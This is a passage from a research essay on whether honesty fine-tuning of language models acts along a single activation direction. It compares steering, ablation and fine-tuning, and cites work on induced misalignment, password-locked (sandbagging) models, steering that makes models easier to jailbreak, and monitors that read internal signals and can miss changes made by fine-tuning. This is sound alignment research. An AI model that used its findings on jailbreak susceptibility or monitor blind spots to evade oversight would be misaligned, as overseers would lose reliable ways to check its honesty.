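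The steering comparison used a version of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct trained on unsafe medical advice. Its activations were recorded as it processed unsafe and safe answers to the same questions. The average for safe answers was subtracted from the average for unsafe ones, and the result was added to the original model at every token, one layer at a time. Steering had the strongest effect in the middle layers. The slope for steering showed no consistent trend with depth, while the slope for fine-tuning in the same model fell almost steadily as the trained layers moved deeper.

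This is a real difference between the two methods, but it is only slight evidence against the claim that fine-tuning adds a constant vector. Steering slopes were noisy at layers where steering produced few unsafe answers. Also, a weight change in the first three layers can alter every later layer, so its effect may not be located where the weights changed.

The way they built the vector matters more. Both averages come from the fine-tuned model. If training added the same vector δ to every activation, then

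(μ_unsafe + δ) − (μ_safe + δ) = μ_unsafe − μ_safe,

where the μs are the averages without that shift. The constant part of the fine-tuning shift disappears, and that is the part version 1 is about. The vector mostly represents the contrast between unsafe and safe text, as an extracted vector would. Averaging the difference between two models on one set of texts keeps δ.

Their approach of comparing methods at matched performance would still be useful for honesty. If honesty fine-tuning acts along a single direction, a steered model and a fine-tuned model that are equally honest on confession prompts should also be about equally honest on MASK. Matching them first would remove the advantage a model gets simply from stronger training or steering.

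Mukherjee and colleagues also describe an earlier result by Soligo and colleagues (2025), who caused broad misalignment with rank-one LoRA updates at a middle layer, where steering also has its strongest effect. This overlap suggests, but doesn't show, that the update and the steering vector work in the same way.

### Removing a direction from the fine-tuned model

If adding a vector makes the original model honest, the vector is sufficient for the behavior. To find out whether the fine-tuned model depends on the same direction, researchers have to remove it from that model. They can do this in several ways, each of which tests something different. Suppose honesty training raises the component along a direction u on tempting prompts and leaves it unchanged on ordinary prompts.

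| Model or intervention | Component on an ordinary prompt | Component on a tempting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5 | 2 |
| Fine-tuned model | 5 | 5 |
| Fine-tuned, minus the average shift of 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Fine-tuned, with the direction ablated | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned, with the original model's component restored | 5 | 2 |

Subtracting the average shift reverses training exactly only if the shift is the same on every prompt. In this example, it undoes half of the change on the tempting prompt and also causes an unwanted change on the ordinary one.

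Ablation removes the whole component along u, both what the original model already had and what training added. If honesty then collapses, the reason may be that any version of the model needs this direction. Ablating it in the original model too would help test this explanation.

Restoring the original model's component along u is the most specific intervention, because it removes only the change that training made to that component at that layer. It requires running both models on the same text. If the fine-tuned model stays honest afterwards, training must also have acted through something other than that change.

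All of these tests need a random direction for comparison. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) illustrates this with an experiment on language-model responses that "derail", though it doesn't study honesty or fine-tuning. Ablating a difference-of-means direction reduced the number of derailed responses from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the experiment and from 23 to 5 out of 50 in the other. Ablating a random direction instead left 19 and 23. The random ablation changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 responses, so it did affect the model, but it barely changed how many responses derailed. Since some responses still derailed after the difference-of-means direction was ablated, that direction seems to account for most of the behavior, but not all of it.

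#### The mean shift may represent the training topic

Removing the mean fine-tuning shift is also complicated because the shift may reflect the subject of the training data more than the behavior the data were meant to teach. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as giving risky financial advice or accepting false facts about baking. It measured the mean shift at the middle layer on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the training.

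Even there, the shift revealed the topic of the training data. When the researchers scaled it up and added it to the fine-tuned models, answers to ordinary requests began to resemble that data. For example, a model trained on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. An AI investigator that could see such results was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the training as one that could only chat with the models.

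Removing the shift made the models worse on their own training data and better on unrelated data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* concludes that the shift is probably a form of overfitting, caused by training examples that all share one subject. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the shift, but in some cases it also made the model learn the intended material less well.

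Confession data also share a subject. The system prompts in Anthropic's dataset cover many topics, but the examples all concern deceptive instructions or lies. The mean shift from a model fine-tuned on these data might therefore represent "this conversation is about deception". Removing it could reduce confessions on prompts like the training data and leave honesty elsewhere unchanged. Adding it to the original model could make that model talk more about deception without making it more honest. Removal tests need held-out tasks as much as comparisons of steering and fine-tuning do.

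### Blocking a direction during training

Researchers can also interfere with a direction during training. For example, they could hold the component along an honesty vector at its original value and see whether the model still becomes honest.

If a model still learns to be honest when the direction is blocked during fine-tuning, that wouldn't refute the single-direction claim, because fine-tuning might act along this direction when it is available and along another when it isn't. Hsu and colleagues' results suggest that alternatives are easy to find, since random directions worked about as well as an extracted one when training could adjust the steering strength. If blocking this direction prevented most of the learning and blocking a random one didn't, that would be much stronger evidence that the learning depends on this direction.

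In a November 2025 Anthropic study, Wang and colleagues tried a related method called preventative steering, which they borrowed from Chen and colleagues' work on persona vectors. They fine-tuned the model on their honesty data while steering it toward dishonesty by subtracting their honesty vector. They then ran the trained model without steering.

The idea is that training will have to compensate. Suppose honest answers require the activation h + δ. While the researchers subtract v, training has to add δ + v to reach it, because

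h − v + (δ + v) = h + δ.

Without the subtraction, the activation becomes h + δ + v, so the model should be even more honest than after ordinary fine-tuning. But preventative steering did not seem to beat the prompting baseline. Wang and colleagues show the result in a chart and give no numbers in the text.

This does not settle the single-direction claim. The prediction of extra honesty depends on v being a good honesty vector for the tested models, and the vector used raised honesty less than fine-tuning did. The model could also learn to compensate without adding v, either by cancelling the push in later layers or by producing the right words despite it.

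Even perfect compensation wouldn't show how ordinary fine-tuning works. In the equation, training has to add v to undo the interference, whatever the direction of δ. So if v does promote honesty, the final model should be more honest even if ordinary training never moves along v.

The comparison they describe for preventative steering is also with prompting. Comparing it with the same fine-tuning without steering, and with steering along a random vector, would show the effect of steering during training more clearly. Preventative steering was designed to improve honesty, so its failure is mainly evidence about how useful it is.

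### The missing test for honesty

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have fitted a vector to an honesty-trained language model. Góral and colleagues did the reverse in their comparison on MASK, training the LoRA to imitate the steering vector.

Some evidence suggests that an optimized vector would do better than an extracted one. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) trains an honesty intervention by gradient descent, without a fine-tuned model to imitate, and reports that this finds usable directions that subtracting activations misses. Xu and colleagues' psychopathy test had a similar result. A weak result from an extracted honesty vector, like the one on the smaller Qwen3 model, may therefore greatly understate what a single vector can do.

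The method carries over to language models with little change. A language model predicts probabilities for the next token where a diffusion model predicts a velocity, so a researcher would choose v to minimize the average of

KL(p_tuned ‖ p_original+v)

over the tokens of answers that the fine-tuned model has written. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models give every token the same probability and grows as they diverge. To test version 1 at one layer, the researcher would add a single v there, at every token. Repeating the fit with one vector per layer would show how much of any shortfall comes from the restriction to one layer.

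The loss weights all words equally, but honesty may depend on only a few of them. A vector could match most of a confession's wording and still leave "no" more likely than "yes" at the start. A vector could also fit less well overall and still reproduce most of the change in behavior. In Meral and colleagues' text-trained model, the fitted vectors closed only 69 percent of the gap in velocity but recovered 94 percent of the gain in legible text. Honesty therefore has to be measured on held-out tasks, even when the loss on confessions is low.

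Fitting the vector may not require much data. For legible text, Meral and colleagues got 94 percent of the full fit's gain from 64 distinct prompts when they started from the averaged vectors, and all of it when they started from zero. For honesty, the variety of the prompts could matter more. A vector fitted only to confessions might fail on tests unlike its training examples, as Gemma's trigger vector did.

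## What partial matches show

Suppose a study adds an extracted honesty vector to the original model. It measures the vector's cosine with the mean fine-tuning shift and the share of fine-tuning's gain that the vector recovers on held-out tasks. Each result can be high (close to what a repeat of the same experiment would give) or low (close to what unrelated controls give). For each combination, the table shows which versions of the claim could still describe what training did: a constant vector (version 1), one direction with variable strength (version 2), a few directions (version 3), or no low-dimensional summary (version 4).

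| Cosine | Share of gain | Versions that survive | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Version 1 is the simplest account. Versions 2 and 3 survive, and version 4 becomes unlikely. | Both methods teach a habit that accompanies honesty, such as confessing whenever asked. A small part of the shift outside the vector does the work in the fine-tuned model. |
| Low | High | All four. Version 1 could hold along a different direction. | Different directions affect the same later layers. The original model is easy to tip toward honesty. |
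| High | Low | All four, but version 1 needs a longer or slightly different vector. | The strength has to vary between prompts. Training also made important changes at other layers. |
| Low | Low | All four. | The honesty vector is poor, or the researcher steered at the wrong layer. |

None of these results refutes the single-direction claim, because both numbers are for an extracted vector, not a fitted one. The published Qwen3 comparison gives the share of gain for two models but no cosine, so each model could belong in either of two rows.

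A low cosine can plausibly occur with a high share. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted 11 refusal directions from Gemma-2-9B, using different kinds of request, such as harmful, incomplete or impossible ones. The cosines between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were almost at right angles. Yet steering along any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in nearly the same proportion. The vectors differed mainly in how they made the model refuse, with some leading it to state a policy and others leading it to ask for missing information. Similarly, a score that only counts lies would not distinguish a steered model that avoids the question from a fine-tuned one that confesses.

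That match has a weakness, because most of the vectors brought refusal close to its maximum at the strengths Joad and colleagues report. Any two vectors that make a model refuse nearly everything will look alike, so honesty comparisons should include moderate strengths.

The low cosine is also weak evidence that the behavior needs more than one direction. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) describes a method that controls refusal by learning to rotate activations, without using the refusal direction. The rotated activations end up far from that direction, but the paper doesn't treat this as evidence for a second one, because unrelated directions are nearly orthogonal anyway. It suggests forcing the rotation toward the refusal direction and measuring what is lost. The equivalent test for honesty would be to fine-tune on confessions while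 letting the activations at one layer move only along the honesty vector.

A high cosine with a low share of the gain recovered has occurred before. In Meral and colleagues' text-trained image model, the averaged vectors recovered little of the gain, although fitted vectors very close to them recovered most of it.

These two numbers best support version 1 when both are high. Even then, the vector must also have the right length, since Hewitt found a single vector that steers toward a different task at each of four strengths.

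### When steering matches fine-tuning on some tasks only

Steering might, for example, match fine-tuning at getting a model to reveal hidden instructions but do much worse at stopping it from lying in an assigned role. The most obvious explanation is version 3, in which training added several directions and the vector contains only some of them. A single direction could also produce this pattern if the examples used to compute the vector were too narrow.

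A partial match may mean that the vector was built from too narrow a set of examples. When Joad and colleagues removed a direction derived from safety refusals, the model largely stopped refusing harmful requests, but it still declined 30 to 50 percent of requests in categories such as incomplete questions and tasks beyond its abilities. Removing one direction built from a mixture of all 11 kinds of request suppressed refusal broadly, so the remaining refusals in the first test don't establish that refusal needs several directions. A researcher with a partial match on honesty could likewise rebuild the vector from more varied examples, still keeping the test tasks out, before concluding that one direction is not enough.

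Sometimes one direction isn't enough, or at least nobody has found the right one. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested sets of one, two, three and five directions on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B to find when adding another stops improving control, both for inducing refusal and for suppressing it. For refusals that come from safety training, adding directions beyond the first didn't improve control. For refusals of harmless requests, which the models gave because they were instructed to refuse everything, even five directions didn't give reliable control. So the number of directions a behavior needs can depend on what triggers it, and "honesty" may cover situations that differ as much as these.

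Under version 2, a partial match means that the direction is right but the strength should vary, so the steered model should match the fine-tuned one on every task once the researcher sets a separate strength for each. This test is only a diagnosis, because setting those strengths requires knowing the task, and steering with a constant vector does not. The researcher should also check that the unmatched task measures honesty. In a password-locked model, for example, part of the gain from fine-tuning may be recovered skill.

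### Whether the two methods fix the same answers

The share of gain recovered compares totals, so it can't show whether steering and fine-tuning correct the same answers. In an invented example, the original model answers 30 of 100 held-out questions honestly, the fine-tuned model 60 and the steered model 50. Steering's gain of 20 is 67 percent of fine-tuning's gain of 30, whether or not the two methods correct the same answers.

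If neither method turns an honest answer into a dishonest one, fine-tuning fixes 30 of the original model's 70 failures and steering fixes 20. The two sets of fixed questions could have anywhere from 0 to 20 questions in common without changing these totals.

If the two sets were unrelated, each of steering's 20 fixes would have a 30-in-70 chance of also being one of fine-tuning's, so the expected overlap is 20 × 30/70, or about 8.6. Suppose the observed overlap is 18:

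| | Fine-tuning fixes it | Fine-tuning doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering fixes it | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Steering doesn't | 12 | 38 | 50 |
| Total | 30 | 40 | 70 |

The overlap expected by chance has a standard deviation of about 1.9, so the observed overlap of 18 is five standard deviations above the chance mean. This is much more informative than the 67 percent figure, which would be the same if there were no overlap.

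A common way to summarize such a table is error consistency, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) uses to compare image classifiers with people. It corrects the rate of agreement for chance:

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp), with p_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Here p_obs is the observed rate of agreement, and p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. Without the correction, agreement mostly reflects accuracy. As *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out, two observers who are each right 95 percent of the time agree on 90.5 percent of items even if their errors are unrelated.

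In the example, the two methods agree on 56 of the 70 failures (18 that both fix and 38 that neither fixes), or 80 percent. They would agree on 53 percent by chance, so κ is 0.57. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) explains that the limits on κ depend on how far apart the success rates are. Because steering fixes fewer questions than fine-tuning, the highest possible κ here is 0.70 rather than 1, even if fine-tuning also fixed all 20 questions that steering fixes.

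The calculation should leave out the 30 questions that the original model already answered honestly. Both altered models keep those answers, so counting them would give a κ of 0.34 even if the fixes overlapped only by chance.

Differences in difficulty are a more serious problem. Suppose 35 of the 70 failures are borderline cases that almost any intervention might fix, and neither method can fix the other 35. The expected overlap is then 20 × 30/35, or 17.1, so an observed 18 would be unremarkable. A researcher can check for this by sampling the original model many times, grouping the questions by how often it answers them honestly, and calculating the expected overlap within each group.

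Meral and colleagues ran a similar test on their image model trained on composition, using 146 prompts on which the original model had failed from three other starting noises. The steering vectors recovered 97.7 percent of the tuned model's gain on these hard prompts. The steered model solved 33.3 percent of the cases that the original and tuned models both failed and a much larger share of those that training had fixed, so its successes followed the tuned model's.

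#### The fine-tuned model's agreement with itself

Perfect overlap is an unrealistic target, because even training the same model again on the same data doesn't produce it. Runs that differ only in the random seed, which sets things like the order of the training examples, give different answers. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a small language model from 2019, five times on each of 13 tasks. On one task, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, accuracy averaged 68.4 percent with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, but two runs gave the same answer to only 79 percent of the questions. On another task with two options per question, accuracy averaged 73.2 percent and agreement was 67.6 percent. Agreement would have been about 60 percent if the runs' errors were unrelated.

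We can't expect a steered model to match a training run more closely than a second training run would. Suppose a second honesty run also fixes 30 failures, 24 of them the same as in the first. The κ between the two runs is then 0.65, so steering's 0.57 is close to the best match that can be expected. If the κ between the runs were 0.95, a score of 0.57 would mean that steering left much of the training's effect unexplained.

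The ceiling also depends on which sources of randomness it includes. When Meral and colleagues compared the tuned model with itself, they changed the starting noise but didn't retrain the model. The steered model scored slightly above this ceiling on legible text, probably because its images started from the same noise as the tuned model's original images, while the repeat images did not. When a language model samples its answers, they vary with both the sampling and the training run, so a study should repeat both.

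### Controls for a convincing test

A match between steering and fine-tuning is hard to interpret without the following controls.

- Choose the layer and strength on separate data. The best of ten strengths on the test set is partly the luckiest. With 100 questions and a true honesty rate of 50 percent, a score varies by about 5 points by chance, so the best of ten equally good settings would average about 58 percent if their errors were independent. A researcher who tunes on the test set could also adjust the strength until the steered model's score equals the fine-tuned one's, and the match would then mean nothing.
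- Add random vectors of the same length at the same layer. Some lies are easy to disrupt, and a random push may stop them as well as an honesty vector does. One random vector could be unusually good or bad, so the test needs several.
- Fine-tune another copy on unrelated data. Ordinary chat data also made the Qwen3 models more truthful, so part of the gain may not depend on honest examples. The overlap table is useful here too. If this control fixes most of the 18 questions that steering and honesty training both fix, the overlap has little to do with honesty.
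- Check that the answers are coherent. An incoherent answer is not a lie, so a judge that only looks for lies will reward a vector that breaks the model. In their refusal experiments, Wang and colleagues counted a response as a success only if it showed the intended behavior and was also coherent. When they removed three or five directions from Qwen2.5-3B, coherence began to suffer and the score fell. Without the second condition, garbled text would have counted as successful suppression of refusal.
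- Compare side effects, including refusals, false confessions and lost accuracy. Two models can be equally honest on a test and differ greatly in what else has changed.

### Matching the side effects

Standard checks can miss important side effects of steering. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) ask separately whether a steered model keeps its general abilities, whether it keeps behaviors closely related to the steered one, and whether it keeps those related behaviors when the input is unusual or adversarial. They tested five steering methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters.

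One of their experiments tests something fairly close to honesty. They steered models to answer from a supplied text when it contradicts what the models learned in training. For example, the text might name Duke as the winner of the 1994 college basketball championship, when the model learned that Arkansas won. With a difference-of-means vector, Llama-3.1-8B gave the text's answer 52 percent of the time, up from 35 percent. Its accuracy on questions without any text only fell from 49 to 48 percent, so the vector seemed to affect only the intended behavior.

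Goyal and Daumé then supplied texts that were on topic but irrelevant, such as a sentence about who won in 1996. Accuracy fell from 46 to 25 percent. Across all the models and methods, it fell by 10 to 25 points, while accuracy without a text never fell by more than 7. The vectors had apparently made the models rely on whatever text they were given, relevant or not. Steering against needless refusals had a similar hidden side effect. The models still refused most plainly harmful requests but became easier to jailbreak, meaning that they more often gave harmful answers to disguised requests.

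For honesty, the equivalent of the irrelevant text is a false accusation. A vector that makes a model agree with any accuser will score well on every question about a real lie, and the flaw will show only in conversations where the model has nothing to confess. The equivalent of a jailbreak might be a user who insists, with invented evidence, that the model is hiding something.

Goyal and Daumé compared steered models with unsteered ones, not with fine-tuned ones. To test the single-direction claim, a researcher would first use separate data to adjust the steering strength until the steered model is as honest as the fine-tuned one. If steering can't reach that level, an earlier checkpoint from fine-tuning can serve as the comparison. The researcher would then compare the two models' side effects. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that both models answer 60 of 100 questions honestly, but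 the fine-tuned one makes false confessions in 4 percent of innocent conversations and the steered one in 30 percent. Steering and fine-tuning would then have changed the model in quite different ways, despite the equal honesty scores.

Matching side effects can be better evidence than a matching gain, because nobody tuned either method to produce them. Many strong interventions make a model somewhat less accurate, so an equal loss on a knowledge test is weak evidence. It is stronger evidence if both models start refusing the same few kinds of harmless question, because general damage is less likely to explain that.

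### Steering the fine-tuned model

Another test adds the honesty vector to the fine-tuned model. Adding more of the vector may still have an effect even if training has already moved the model along it, so a further gain doesn't necessarily mean that fine-tuning works through a separate mechanism.

A further gain from adding steering to a fine-tuned model is compatible with a single mechanism. Suppose the model answers each question honestly once the push along the vector exceeds that question's threshold. If fine-tuning pushes by 1.5 and steering by 1, the combined push is 2.5, so the model also answers honestly on questions with thresholds between 1.5 and 2.5. In that case, training hadn't pushed as far as it could. The honesty-trained Claude models had room to improve in this sense, since an honesty prompt made them more honest still.

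If stacking the two methods brings no further gain, that is also inconclusive. In the worked example, the two methods fix 32 different questions between them. If the combination fixes all of those questions and no others, it adds only two honest answers to fine-tuning's 60, whatever the mechanisms are. The remaining 38 questions may need something that neither method supplies. Stacking could also fail because the combined changes damage the model, or because training has rotated the direction that the vector relies on.

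Testing many strengths gives more information than testing one. Let H(α) be the honesty rate when a researcher adds the vector at strength α. If fine-tuning amounts to adding the same vector at strength s, then

H_tuned(α) = H_original(α + s)

for every α, including negative ones. The fine-tuned model's curve should be the original model's curve moved sideways by s, and at α = −s the fine-tuned model should be as dishonest as the original. A clear failure of this prediction would count against version 1 for that vector.

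Matching curves would still not show that training moved along the vector. Suppose a model has two internal signals, t for how strongly it represents the truth and p for the pressure to lie, and it answers honestly whenever t is greater than p. The honesty vector raises t by 2, while fine-tuning lowers p by 2. Adding the vector to the fine-tuned model raises t − p by a total of 4, just as doubling the vector would in the original model, so the curves match perfectly. But the two changes are at right angles in the plane of t and p.

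### Why equal behavior can't prove an equal mechanism

The steered and fine-tuned models in that example are equally honest on every question, because honesty depends only on t − p. Testing them on more held-out questions would therefore not distinguish them.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a general form of the argument. For a small push, the change in the model's output scores is approximately αJv, where the matrix J describes how sensitive those scores are to each entry of the activation. If there is another vector v₀ with Jv₀ = 0, then

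J(v + v₀) = Jv,

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect to this approximation. Since v₀ can be any length, v + v₀ can point in a very different direction from v.

They also looked for such vectors in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For five traits, they extracted one vector by difference of means and another by principal component analysis. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but text classifiers measured only small differences in the steered models' output. For truthfulness, the cosines were 0.08 in Llama and −0.32 in Qwen, and the outputs differed by only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

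The experiment is weaker evidence than the algebra. Truthfulness was judged from the text by a general-purpose classifier, a crude measure, and in another of Venkatesh and Kurapath's tests the truthfulness scores differed by about 0.7 standard deviations. They also measured the scores for the next token directly. In Llama, adding an orthogonal vector of equal length to the truthfulness vector changed these scores 59 percent as much as the truthfulness vector had. In Qwen, it changed them slightly more than the truthfulness vector had. The classifiers' scores were therefore similar, but the outputs were far from identical.

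The algebra also has a gap, because J differs from prompt to prompt and v₀ must have no effect on the output for any of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that 86 to 94 percent of the dimensions are inert, but they base this on how little the activations vary there, and they acknowledge that they haven't verified that those dimensions don't affect the outputs. Each new kind of prompt can rule out some vectors that were equivalent on the earlier ones, so broad held-out testing narrows the set of possible mechanisms but can't reduce it to one.

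The most useful additional tests are those in which the candidate mechanisms would produce different results. If p also makes the model follow legitimate instructions, lowering p will make the fine-tuned model less obedient, while raising t will not. A test of ordinary instruction-following would then distinguish the two models when honesty tests could not. If nothing else in the model uses p, only a measurement or intervention inside the model can reveal the difference. That difference would matter to anyone who monitors the model by reading t, because steering changes the reading and fine-tuning that lowers p does not.
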